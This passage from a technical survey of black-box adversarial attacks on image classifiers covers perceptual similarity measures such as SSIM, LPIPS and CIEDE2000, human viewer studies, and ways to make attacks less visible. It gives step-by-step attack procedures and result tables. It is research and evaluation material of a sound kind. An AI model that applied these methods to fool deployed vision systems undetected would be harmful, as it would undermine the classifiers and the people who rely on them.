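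A surrogate's usefulness also depends on how well it matches the target. Nearly all the surrogate-assisted score-based attacks in Suya and colleagues' survey assume that the surrogate's training data closely resembles the target's. *TransferBench* tested attacks that use several surrogates in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including different combinations of surrogates and targets. The attacks did not generalize well to the harder settings, and refining them with queries to the target brought little or no benefit. BlackboxBench's results are therefore a better guide to attacks with a well-matched surrogate than to attacks on an unfamiliar commercial service.

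The target's architecture also matters. For most attacks in BlackboxBench, ViT-B/16 and the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt-T were harder targets than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception v3 was just as hard for some attacks, such as Bandits and Parsimonious. Zheng and colleagues plotted the regions that each network assigns to different classes around three images. The regions were more fragmented for ResNet-50 and VGG-19, so a small change could more easily cross into another class. Three images are too few to establish that this fragmentation caused the difference in difficulty.

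Their measure of difficulty, the average number of queries in successful attacks divided by the success rate, also gives too little weight to failures. For the l2 attacks on Inception v3 above, it is about 1,010 for SimBA and 1,180 for Square Attack, so SimBA would still appear better. Tariolle and Yger's results do not fit the ranking of architectures either, since Square Attack with cross-entropy loss failed more often against their ResNet-50 than against ViT-B/16.

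### What a comparison must state

- The target network and its exact weights, the number of images, and how the researcher chose them.
- The norm, the perturbation limit, and whether the attack is targeted.
- The budget in queries, including restarts, and the budget for which any schedule was set.
- What each answer contains, and which surrogates or extra data each attack uses.
- The loss, the settings, where the researcher tuned them, and which figures come from other papers.
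- The success rate at several budgets, and whether the query averages include failures.
- The number of random seeds and the computing time per image.

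## What SSIM and other perceptual measures capture

A norm weights every pixel equally and ignores how the changes are arranged in the image. Perceptual measures are designed to estimate how different two images look to a person. The most common one in research on adversarial examples is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli published in 2004 for judging the quality of distorted images.

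### The SSIM formula

SSIM compares a small patch x of the original with the patch y in the same place in the altered image. It multiplies three terms:

brightness = (2μ_x μ_y + C1) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C1)

contrast = (2σ_x σ_y + C2) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C2)

structure = (σ_xy + C3) / (σ_x σ_y + C3)

Here μ is the mean pixel value of a patch, σ is its standard deviation, and σ_xy is the covariance, which is large if the two patches are light and dark in the same places. All three terms equal 1 when the patches are identical. The structure term is negative if light and dark swap places, so SSIM ranges from −1 to 1.

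The constants stop the terms from becoming unstable when a patch is nearly black or nearly flat. As Hameed and György (2021) restate the usual choice, C1 is the square of 0.01 times the range of pixel values, and C2 is the square of 0.03 times that range. For values from 0 to 1, this gives C1 = 0.0001 and C2 = 0.0009. With C3 set to half of C2, the contrast and structure terms combine into one:

SSIM = brightness · (2σ_xy + C2) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C2)

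*Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya, 2021) describes the usual way to compute SSIM for a whole image. A window slides across both images, the formula gives a score at each position, and the SSIM of the image is the average of these scores. The 2004 version uses a window 11 pixels wide that weights the central pixels most.

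### The same change on a flat and a textured patch

Suppose a flat grey patch, treated as a single window, has every pixel at 0.5. One attacker raises every pixel by 0.05, and another adds alternating stripes of +0.05 and −0.05. Both perturbations have the same l-infinity and l2 norms. A third attacker adds the same stripes to a textured patch that has a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.04 and a pattern unrelated to the stripes.

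| Patch | Change | Brightness | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | uniform shift | 0.995 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Flat | stripes | 1 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Textured | stripes | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The stripes leave the mean at 0.5 but add a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025. On the flat patch, the original variance and the covariance are both zero, so SSIM is 0.0009 / (0.0025 + 0.0009) = 0.26. On the textured patch, the covariance is 0.04 and the new variance is 0.0425, so SSIM is (0.08 + 0.0009) / (0.0825 + 0.0009) = 0.97. SSIM is higher on the textured patch because the same stripes are small compared with the variation already there.

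People find noise harder to see in texture than in smooth areas. *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss* (Quan, Guo and Srivastava, 2021) shows two noisy copies of one photograph with the same peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is the l2 norm converted to a logarithmic scale. The noise is obvious where it is spread evenly across the copy, but hard to see in the copy where it follows the edges and textures.

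The effect can outweigh a large difference in the l-infinity norm. In *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a perturbation of only 4/255 was visible in the sea and sky of a photograph. Perturbations guided by a model of the smallest changes people can notice altered some pixels by about 14.5/255, yet they were very hard to see and had an average SSIM of 0.98.

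### What SSIM misses

SSIM compares patches at fixed positions, so moving the content slightly can lower the score sharply. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives an example in which a small picture of a horse and a slightly transformed copy look much the same but have an SSIM of only 0.36.

SSIM can also be high for images of different subjects. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, and 0.95 between a portrait and a version of it with another actor's face. Adding uniform noise to the originals gave lower scores, 0.77 and 0.87, even though the subject stayed the same.

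SSIM also hardly changes under a uniform shift, as the first row of the table shows. That is sensible for judging photographs, since a slightly brighter copy still looks fine. But a large block of altered colour can also score well, because the shift is uniform within every window that lies completely inside the block, and the score drops noticeably only in windows that cross its edges.

### LPIPS

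LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares images using the internal features of a neural network trained to classify photographs. Early layers of such a network respond to edges and colours, and later layers respond to textures and parts of objects.

1. Run both images through the network and record the features at several layers. At each position in a layer, the features form a list of numbers.
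2. Scale each list to length 1. Call the results a for the original and b for the altered image.
3. Take the squared differences, weight them, average over positions and add up the layers:

   LPIPS = Σ over layers l of the average over positions of Σ_k w_lk (a_lk − b_lk)²

The index k runs over the features in a layer. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights w to the choices of people who saw a patch and two distorted versions of it, and picked the version closer to the original. Identical images have an LPIPS of 0, and larger values mean a greater difference.

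LPIPS can pick up changes in texture that SSIM averages away. However, *Watermarking across Modalities* found that, for the small distortions it studied, LPIPS was worse than older hand-built models of vision at capturing how texture hides distortions.

A more serious problem for this field is that LPIPS is itself a neural network, so adversarial examples can fool it too. Its parameters are public, so an attacker can compute its gradient and look for visible changes that it scores as small, without querying the target classifier. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) lists earlier attacks on LPIPS and the newer measure DreamSim. It also describes R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS adversarially trained on the same kind of human choices. *BiRQA* (2026) notes that many neural measures remain vulnerable despite such defences.

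An LPIPS score is better evidence of perceptual similarity if the attacker did not optimise it. The same applies to SSIM, an explicit formula known to miss some distortions. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of image quality for this reason, and because individual measures can give conflicting results for attacked images.

SSIM and LPIPS can disagree in practice. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares two versions of an attack on AI-generated image detectors. At the same perturbation strength, both versions had an SSIM of about 0.96, but LPIPS was 0.24 for one and 0.38 for the other.

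### CIEDE2000

CIEDE2000 measures the difference between two colours. It starts from the Lab colour space, which describes a colour by its lightness and its positions between green and red and between blue and yellow. The formula splits the difference into lightness, colour strength and hue, and scales each part by how sensitive people are to it around that colour. Changes of the same size in RGB values can therefore give very different CIEDE2000 distances.

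CIEDE2000 gives one distance per pixel, and researchers have to combine these into a score for the image. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) takes the l2 norm of the distances. Such a score doesn't account for each pixel's neighbours. On the flat grey patch, the uniform shift and the stripes have similar average distances, about 4.6 and 4.8, but their SSIM values are 0.995 and 0.26. CIEDE2000 also doesn't account for the way texture hides the stripes.

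The same attack can score well on LPIPS and badly on SSIM. *Anti-I2V* (2026) alters photographs in Lab colour space to stop others from turning them into fake videos. Of the six methods compared, it has the lowest SSIM (0.80) but the third-best LPIPS (0.200). The paper's explanation is that people notice its colour changes less than the SSIM score suggests, but only tests with human viewers can settle this.

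### Norms and human viewers

Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small norm guarantees that an image still looks like the original. They asked 399 people to name the object or digit in small images. One group saw originals and another saw ordinary adversarial examples. A third group saw images that the researchers had altered to mislead people as well as the classifier, within about the same norm. The table gives the share of correct answers:

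| Size of the change | Originals | Ordinary adversarial examples | Altered to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4% to 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2 norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the first row, a team member manually edited handwritten digits. The other two rows use CIFAR-10 images, and their last two columns differ mainly in that the researchers increased SSIM in one and decreased it in the other. So at a fixed norm, images with a higher SSIM were much easier to recognise.

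These limits are loose, however. An l2 norm of 6, spread evenly over a 32-by-32 image, changes each value by about 28 levels out of 255, compared with 3.3 levels for the usual limit on ImageNet. The experiment shows that a norm limit can allow unrecognisable images, but it doesn't show that the usual ImageNet limits allow them.

It is also much easier for an attack to keep an object recognisable than to keep viewers from noticing that the image has been altered. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether bird photographs had been perturbed. Each person judged 50 images: ten photographs in five versions, from unaltered to 8/255. Viewers mostly missed the smallest perturbations. They flagged a majority of images at 4/255, a limit that the Square Attack paper calls imperceptible, and more than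 80% at 8/255. The participants had seen examples beforehand, and four-fifths of the images were perturbed, so they were probably more suspicious than ordinary viewers.

Other studies got lower figures at the same limits. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), viewers comparing original and perturbed photographs of faces did no better than chance at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers who knew that some images were perturbed picked out 27.4% of the perturbed ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. The photographs, attacks and tasks differ, so the results do not establish a single visibility limit for the l-infinity norm.

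The last of these studies also compared four attacks under a single limit of 16/255. Ten people each saw ten images per attack and selected the 20 most perturbed of the 40. They selected 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the others. Since everyone had to choose half the images, these rates show only how noticeable the attacks were relative to each other. But the differences are large for attacks that would count as equally visible in a norm-based comparison.

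### Do perceptual measures agree with viewers?

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, ran six white-box attacks at five strengths on 12 ImageNet photographs. Eighteen people compared each of the 360 results with its original, side by side, and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The table gives the correlation between each measure and the average ratings, first for the values after fitting a curve and then for the rankings alone:

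| Measure | Correlation of values | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| l2 norm | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| l-infinity norm | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable and that perceptual measures should replace them. Their results support this for the l-infinity norm, but not for the l2 norm. For images of equal size, PSNR is the l2 norm on another scale, so the two have the same ranking correlation. That correlation was higher than SSIM's, and MAD was the only one of the 15 measures with a higher one.

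The high correlations are also partly due to the range of perturbation strengths, which ran from invisible to severe. Almost any measure can distinguish a faint perturbation from a glaring one. Comparing attacks requires ranking images that are all near the limit of visibility, which is harder.

A much larger study, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), found far weaker agreement. It tested six attacks that have no norm limit, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, a type of image generator. Each of 346 people rated 50 real and 50 attacked images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Attacked images averaged between −0.5 and −1.7, depending on the attack, and real ones between 0.6 and 1.0, so none of the attacks passed as unmodified.

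Fazlija and colleagues then correlated the ratings with 15 measures, including SSIM and LPIPS. The best measure reached a rank correlation of 0.46 on one attack and 0.27 on another, and stayed below 0.2 on the other four. SSIM had the lowest correlation of all 15, at 0.07, on an attack that shifts hue and saturation.

Several differences explain why these correlations are so much lower than in 2019. The viewers did not see the original next to the attacked image, so they judged whether the picture looked real, not how much it differed from the original. A wall can change colour a lot and still look natural. The ratings are also noisy, with fewer than two per image on average for one of the colour attacks, compared with 18 in the earlier study. But noise cannot be the whole explanation, because for the attack with the most ratings per image, about ten, the highest correlation any measure reached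 was 0.10, lower than for any other attack.

Even a small viewer study can show that a metric ranks attacks wrongly. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), 72 people rated how noticeable the artefacts of three attacks were on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 to 74.1% of the images from the DA attack and 61.1% of those from CMUA. Total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, ranked these two in the opposite order, with 61.0 for DA and 156.3 for CMUA (lower is supposed to be better). Unaltered images also received a 4 or 5 in 7.4% of their ratings, so a study needs to include them as a baseline.

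### Why SSIM values from different papers may not match

The attacked images in *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, have an average LPIPS of 0.24 and an average SSIM of 0.63 at a perturbation limit of 16/255. The attack mentioned above with the same LPIPS had an SSIM of 0.96. This gap may be due to differences in the images and perturbations, or to the software, since small choices in computing SSIM can change the result as much as switching to another attack.

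The stripes of ±0.05 illustrate this. The first row below uses an image that is half flat and half textured, like the two patches above. The other rows use only the flat patch.

| Choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | score each window, then average: 0.62 | one mean and variance for the whole image: 0.94 |
| Colour | score each colour channel, then average: 0.26 | convert to greyscale first: 0.92 |
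| Range of values in C1 and C2 | 0 to 1: 0.26 | −1 to 1: 0.59 |
| Resolution | full size: 0.26 | shrink to half size first: 1.00 |

Hameed and György write the formula with statistics for the whole image, as in the right-hand column of the first row. This version no longer reflects that the stripes lie partly on a flat area, because the textured half keeps the variance of the whole image high.

In the colour row, the stripes alternate between magenta (red and blue raised by 0.05, green lowered by 0.05) and green (the reverse). The standard greyscale conversion weights red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, so the changes nearly cancel and leave grey stripes of ±0.009. Square Attack chooses the sign for each channel at random, so on average a quarter of its starting stripes are magenta or green.

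Shrinking the image averages each light stripe with its dark neighbour, and the pattern disappears. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* partly avoids this problem by stating that it computes every measure at 224 by 224 pixels. Window size also matters, because if a stripe is wider than the window, most windows contain only a uniform shift and score 0.995.

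LPIPS also has variants, because its value depends on the underlying network and the image size. Researchers comparing attacks by either measure should therefore recompute it for every attack with the same code instead of copying values from earlier papers.

### Why no threshold marks invisibility

Even with identical code, an SSIM of 0.95 can mean different things for different images, because averaging over windows hides where the distortion is. If a tenth of a photograph is flat sky and the rest is textured, the stripes of ±0.05 give an average SSIM of 0.90, even though the sky alone scores 0.26. Another image could have the same average with a faint disturbance everywhere and no part that stands out.

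LPIPS also varies widely between images at the same limit. In *RAID*, the average LPIPS is 0.09 at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and 0.24 at 16/255, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Many images at 8/255 must therefore score worse than some at 16/255. *RAID* does not call any of its perturbations imperceptible, because a low score shows only that the measured distortion is low.

Whether people notice a change also depends on viewing conditions that the formulas leave out. Fezza and colleagues fixed the lighting and seated viewers at a distance of about seven times the picture's height, but someone who zooms in on a phone may see much more. A viewer who can flip between the original and the altered image will notice changes that nobody would spot in the altered image alone. At best, a similarity threshold keeps most images below a chosen detection rate for one kind of attack and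 one viewing task, and researchers have to measure that rate with people.

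## Ways to add a perceptual constraint to an attack

The attacker has both the original and the altered image, so computing SSIM or LPIPS takes time but no queries. Researchers use these measures in four ways:

- Reporting: run an ordinary attack and measure the similarity of the final images.
- Threshold: count an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong and the similarity is above a set limit.
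- Penalty: add λ · (1 − SSIM) to the loss, where λ sets how much similarity matters.
- Restricted search: propose only changes that are likely to harm similarity little.

Reporting perceptual similarity does not change the attack. The other three methods can lengthen the search, because the changes that fool a classifier fastest are often the most visible.

Many recent papers only report perceptual similarity and do not constrain it. *GreedyPixel* (2025) uses SSIM to evaluate a black-box attack. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* lists nine quality measures alongside the number of queries. For one label-only attack, doubling the queries from 360 to 720 raised SSIM only from 0.610 to 0.627. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still penalises the l2 norm and leaves a perceptual loss to future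 work.

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) set similarity thresholds for a successful attack in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. An untargeted attack counts only if SSIM is at least 0.99 or, in a separate test, if LPIPS is at most 0.05. For targeted attacks, they relax these limits to 0.75 and 0.3. They also plot the success rate against the threshold, which is more informative than a single cut-off.

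An attack that stops at the first misclassified image has only that image to test against the similarity threshold. The attacker can instead continue and choose the misclassified image most similar to the original, which Hameed and György call SSIM filtering. In a 20-step white-box attack on CIFAR-10, filtering raised the success rate by about 6% to 11% when they required an SSIM of at least 0.8. Filtering suits label-only attacks well because they keep producing misclassified images until the query budget runs out. Score-based attacks need extra queries to use it.

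### Where a penalty enters the search

In random search, the penalty changes the rule for keeping a proposal. The attacker compares

J = margin loss + λ · (1 − SSIM)

before and after the change. Suppose a new square lowers the margin loss from 0.60 to 0.55 and SSIM from 0.97 to 0.96. With λ = 1, J falls from 0.63 to 0.59 and the attacker keeps the square. With λ = 10, J rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and the attacker discards it, so a query that found a useful change brings no progress. The attack still ends when the margin loss goes below zero, whatever the value of J. A suitable λ depends on the scale of the loss, so a value that works with raw scores may be far too large with probabilities.

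In evolutionary search, the penalty becomes part of the fitness score. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, use a genetic algorithm to add wrinkles to a photograph, as if someone had printed it on cloth. Their targets are CLIP models, which classify an image by finding the text description that fits it best. The quality of a candidate is

Q = (1 − a) · SSIM + a · (1 − LPIPS)

with a between 0 and 1. The fitness then depends on whether the classifier is already wrong:

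still right: fitness = (1 − b) · A + b · Q

wrong: fitness = 1 + c · Q

A is a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the true class loses probability, and b and c are weights. With b = 0.3 and c = 0.5, a near miss with A = 0.9 and Q = 0.95 scores 0.915, and a success with Q = 0.4 scores 1.2. Every success outranks every failure, and successes are ranked by quality. A large b is risky because the unaltered photograph has perfect quality, so the search may settle close to it.

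SSIM also heavily penalizes wrinkles, which shift the image's content slightly. Hu and colleagues combine the two measures because they consider neither sufficient alone.

An attacker who estimates gradients can treat the two parts of the loss separately:

g = estimated gradient of the classifier's loss − λ · exact gradient of SSIM

Only the first part needs queries. Running NES on the combined loss would give the attacker a very poor estimate of a gradient they can compute exactly.

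However, the two parts differ greatly in length. With 25 random directions on an Inception v3 image, the NES estimate is about 100 times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all of it is noise. If the attacker moves each value by the sign of g, noise determines most of the signs and the SSIM term has little influence on any one step, so λ may have to be much larger than the formula suggests. The SSIM term also has no effect at the start, because SSIM is at its maximum at the original image and its gradient there is zero.

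### Why an SSIM limit has no clipping step

Under an l-infinity limit, each pixel value has its own permitted range, so the attacker can clip each one separately. An SSIM limit has no such ranges, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on its neighbours. The set of images whose SSIM is above a given limit is also not convex in general, so the image halfway between two permitted images may not be permitted.

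Pochimireddy and colleagues show that the problem becomes manageable for a single window. Take the patches x and y with their means subtracted, and require the combined contrast and structure term to be at least s. For a window of n pixels, the permitted patches form a ball:

‖y − x/s‖² ≤ (1/s² − 1) · ‖x‖² + (1/s − 1) · n · C2

An attacker could move any patch back to the edge of this ball in one step. (The radius printed in the paper omits the −1 in the first bracket, so it would allow large changes even at s = 1.) The centre of the ball is x/s, a version of the patch with more contrast, so increasing the contrast lowers SSIM less than an equal decrease does. The one-step correction does not work for a whole photograph, because the limit applies to the average SSIM over thousands of overlapping windows.

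The single window does show how much an SSIM limit varies from place to place. Take stripes of ±a that leave the mean unchanged and are unrelated to the pattern of the patch, whose variance is σ². They keep SSIM at s or above if

a² ≤ (2σ² + C2) · (1 − s)/s

With C2 = 0.0009 and a threshold of 0.9, a² may reach 0.0009/9 = 0.0001 on a flat patch, so the stripes may reach ±0.01. On a patch with a variance of 0.04, a² may reach 0.0809/9 = 0.009, and the stripes ±0.095. In levels out of 255:

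| SSIM threshold | Largest stripes, flat patch | Largest stripes, textured patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.4 | 42 |
| 0.90 | 2.6 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 1.8 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 7.3 |

For comparison, an l-infinity limit of 0.05 allows changes of up to 12.75 levels on both patches. A threshold of 0.99 effectively rules out stripes on the flat patch, because an ordinary image file cannot store a change smaller than one level.

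The SSIM limit is much weaker against a uniform shift. At a threshold of 0.9, an attacker could brighten a flat patch of mid-grey by 0.30, or 76 levels. A norm limit is therefore worth keeping alongside SSIM.

Instead of clipping, the attacker can compute the SSIM of each candidate before submitting it, and reject the candidate and draw another if the score is too low. Rejected candidates use no queries. Alternatively, the attacker can scale the perturbation down, replacing x + δ with x + tδ for some t below 1. For small changes, SSIM falls steadily as t grows, so halving the search interval ten times finds the largest permitted t to within 0.001, again without queries.

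Scaling back can waste much of the allowance. For example, if stripes of ±0.05 cover a photograph that is half flat and half textured, the attacker must shrink them to about ±0.015 everywhere to bring the average SSIM up to 0.9 (ignoring windows that straddle the border), even though they were hard to see on the textured half. If the attacker puts no stripes on the flat half, those on the textured half can reach ±0.14 at the same average SSIM.

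### A white-box attack with SSIM limits

Hameed and György's attack needs the target classifier's gradient, but it shows how to handle an SSIM limit without clipping. They split SSIM into the brightness term S1 and the combined contrast and structure term S2, and give each its own lower limit, ζ1 and ζ2. The images that satisfy either limit then form a convex set, provided that the altered image is not clearly a negative of the original. The attack looks for a low value of

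loss + λ1 · (ζ1 − S1) + λ2 · (ζ2 − S2)

plus two similar terms that enforce this proviso. After every step on the image, the attacker also updates the multipliers λ1 and λ2. A multiplier grows while its limit is broken and shrinks towards zero once the image satisfies it. The attacker therefore doesn't have to find one fixed λ that suits every photograph.

Hameed and György tested the attack on adversarially trained networks and compared it with the elastic net attack, which penalises a mixture of norms. In one example, they started an SSIM attack from the elastic net image of a handwritten 3. The resulting image was almost as far from the original as the elastic net image (l2 norms of 2.67 and 2.69), but it had a higher SSIM (0.58 compared with 0.39) and was still easy to read, while the elastic net image was not.

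On CIFAR-10, the two attacks differed most clearly against the strongest of three defended networks. SSIM was below 0.7 for 4.5% of the elastic net attack's successful images, compared with 0.65% of the SSIM attack's. When Hameed and György required an SSIM of at least 0.9, the SSIM attack's success rate was up to 20% higher than the elastic net attack's.

They had set both limits to 0.99, which together imply an SSIM of at least 0.98. Some successful images fell below 0.7, so the multipliers do not strictly enforce the limits. Hameed and György found that an SSIM of about 0.7 was enough to keep the subject recognisable, but they could still see alterations at 0.95.

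The attack ran nine rounds of 1,000 steps each. Without access to gradients, it would have to estimate one at every step, which would take 450,000 queries at 50 queries per estimate.

### Changing only the safe pixels

Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual quality-preserving black-box attack against deep learning image classifiers*, use the gradient of SSIM, which a black-box attacker can compute even though the gradient of the classifier's loss is hidden. Their attack picks changes that do little harm to the image quality, then queries the classifier to see whether they lower the loss. White-box attacks usually follow the loss first and check the quality afterwards.

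1. Compute the gradient of SSIM at the current image. A small network with one convolutional layer does this. It is just the SSIM formula written as a network, so that standard software can differentiate it.
2. Keep the 66% of pixels where the gradient is smallest. These are the safe region.
3. Pick 20 of them at random and change each by one level up or down, with the same sign in all three colours.
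4. Query the image with this change added and with it subtracted, and keep whichever gives the lower loss. If neither lowers the loss, draw another 20 pixels. After 20 failed draws, accept a change anyway, to escape from a dead end.
5. Repeat until the attack succeeds or SSIM drops below 0.95, which counts as a failure.

SSIM's gradient tends to be small around edges and in texture. Gragnaniello and colleagues point out that classifiers also rely heavily on these areas, so the safe region may contain many of the most useful pixels. But the gradient also depends on how much the attack has already changed each pixel, so the safe region includes flat areas that the attack has hardly touched.

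The main test was a targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 network. The chosen class was always the one with the lowest score, and the attack had to raise its probability above 90%. The attacker could submit only images with whole-number pixel values. Queries and SSIM are averages over successful attacks:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences, value by value | 99.0% | 26,639 | 0.991 |
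| Finite differences, random groups | 95.8% | 5,467 | 0.985 |
| NAttack | 93.0% | 11,459 | 0.986 |
| Quality-preserving attack | 98.6% | 1,593 | 0.989 |

All four have nearly the same SSIM, so the advantage is in using fewer queries. NES succeeded on only 8.7% of the images because rounding to whole numbers removed most of its tiny changes. Without the rounding and the SSIM limit, NES succeeded every time with 1,495 queries, about as many as the quality-preserving attack, but its average SSIM was only 0.880.

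A second test, on a face recognition system, shows what the safe region contributes. The system returned 512 numbers describing each face, and the attacker had to bring them close to those of another person:

| Share of pixels the attack may change | Success rate | Average queries | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 98.0% | 18,348 | 0.981 |
| 66% | 94.2% | 13,265 | 0.976 |
| 100% | 72.0% | 10,636 | 0.968 |

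A smaller safe region makes the attack slower but more likely to finish before SSIM drops below 0.95. The average in the last row, for attacks on the whole image, is an underestimate because it leaves out the 28% of attacks that failed. With steps of two levels instead of one, the success rate fell from 94.2% to 63.2%.

### Learning which pixels to change

Li and Chen (2020), in *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks*, put the penalty into the loss:

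L = max(0, margin loss) + λ · d(x, x + δ)

Here d is 1 − SSIM or LPIPS. This attack uses only the value of d, so it also works with measures that have no usable gradient.

The search distribution gives every pixel its own set of probabilities over a few possible changes. The standard version has three options, −ε, 0 and +ε, and applies the same change to all three colours of a pixel. A 224 by 224 image therefore needs 150,528 probabilities, three for each pixel. The 0 option matters for similarity because it lets the attack leave areas such as a patch of sky unchanged. Square Attack cannot do this, because it changes nearly every value by the full ε.

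1. Start with all the changes equally likely and no perturbation.
2. Draw a new change for every pixel from the current probabilities.
3. Copy the new changes into the best perturbation so far, but only in a square that covers 1% of the image. Leave the other 99% as it was.
4. Query the result and compute L. Stop if the classifier is wrong.
5. Compare L with b, the lowest loss before this query, and adjust the probabilities. Then go back to step 2.

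Step 5 uses a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning that makes choices more likely if they led to a good result. Each pixel's probabilities come from a list of numbers θ, and the attacker updates them by

θ ← θ − η · (L − b) · ∇ log p(δ)

where p(δ) is the probability of the changes in δ and η is the learning rate. If L is below b, these changes become more likely, and if L is above b they become less likely. The formula contains the gradient of the probabilities, which the attacker knows, but not the gradient of L.

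Li and Chen resample only 1% of the pixels because redrawing the whole perturbation would make the loss fluctuate too much. This makes the method very similar to random search with squares of a fixed size, 22 pixels wide on an image 224 pixels wide.

The probabilities may change little in a short attack. With Li and Chen's learning rate of 0.01, a plain gradient step on a result that beats b by 0.3 would raise the probability of the chosen change from 33.3% to 33.4%. Over a few hundred queries, the resampling may therefore contribute more to the attack's success than the learned distribution.

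Treating SSIM as a black box also wastes information. The attacker can compute SSIM exactly, and its gradient would show which pixel changes lower the similarity, but the attacker uses only the sum of SSIM and the classifier's output.

The attack stops as soon as the classifier mislabels the altered image, so the penalty affects the search for that image but does not improve it afterwards. In another version, the attacker tries different values of λ between 0 and 1,000 for each image, which takes many more queries.

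### Searching in the space of an autoencoder

*DASH* (2025) constrains the perturbation with SSIM and finds that LPIPS gives similar results. It mainly tests white-box and transfer attacks, with supplementary tests of query-based attacks.

Khine and colleagues build the restriction into a label-only attack that never computes SSIM during the search. As in AutoZOOM, the attacker searches the compressed space of an autoencoder. Let E be the encoder, G the decoder and z the compressed code that the attacker varies. Submitting G(z) directly would blur the picture, because the reconstruction loses fine detail. They submit

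x + G(z) − G(E(x))

instead. The reconstruction errors largely cancel, and if z has not moved from E(x), the result is exactly the original photograph.

The search itself comes from CGBA, the semicircle attack, so a comparison with CGBA comes close to isolating the effect of the autoencoder. The table gives the average SSIM in untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet images per network:

| Network and attack | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
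|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CGBA | 0.682 | 0.892 |
| ResNet-50, with autoencoder | 0.977 | 0.997 |
| Vision transformer, CGBA | 0.827 | 0.993 |
| Vision transformer, with autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.996 |

The autoencoder helps most when few queries are allowed. On the transformer, the gap is almost gone by 10,000 queries, and at that point CGBA's perturbations are smaller (an average l2 norm of 1.7, compared with 3.1). Khine and colleagues describe an SSIM of 0.992 on this network as noticeable degradation, but it is hard to believe that people would notice it without a test on viewers.

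They also say that subtracting G(E(x)) doubles the dimension of the search space. But G(E(x)) is fixed for any one photograph, so subtracting it shifts the set of images the attacker can reach without adding dimensions. The improvement more likely comes from the cancelled reconstruction errors.

In the targeted version, if the starting code does not produce the chosen class, the attacker adjusts it with up to 50 gradient steps on a cross-entropy loss. Khine and colleagues do not say which network the gradient comes from. If it is the target classifier, attacks that use this step are not fully black-box.

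## What perceptual constraints do to the standard attacks

Li and Chen tested how a perceptual penalty affects six existing attacks. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, and ran each attack with its usual loss and again with λ · (1 − SSIM) added. They set λ to 10, except for AutoZOOM, where they searched for a good value between 0 and 1,000. The table gives the results on Inception v3, without and then with the penalty. Lower values of 1 − SSIM and LPIPS mean less distortion.

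| Attack | Success rate | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.7% / 99.2% | 0.280 / 0.260 | 0.265 / 0.256 | 237 / 278 |
| SignHunter | 98.4% / 97.6% | 0.157 / 0.220 | 0.117 / 0.157 | 450 / 642 |
| NAttack | 99.5% / 97.3% | 0.133 / 0.128 | 0.212 / 0.210 | 524 / 666 |
| Bandits | 96.5% / 80.0% | 0.343 / 0.333 | 0.201 / 0.200 | 935 / 1,318 |
| AutoZOOM | 100% / 100% | 0.038 / 0.028 | 0.059 / 0.048 | 1,010 / 2,245 |
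| TREMBA | 99.0% / 98.5% | 0.161 / 0.160 | 0.188 / 0.185 | – |
| Li and Chen's attack | – / 98.7% | – / 0.075 | – / 0.094 | – / 731 |

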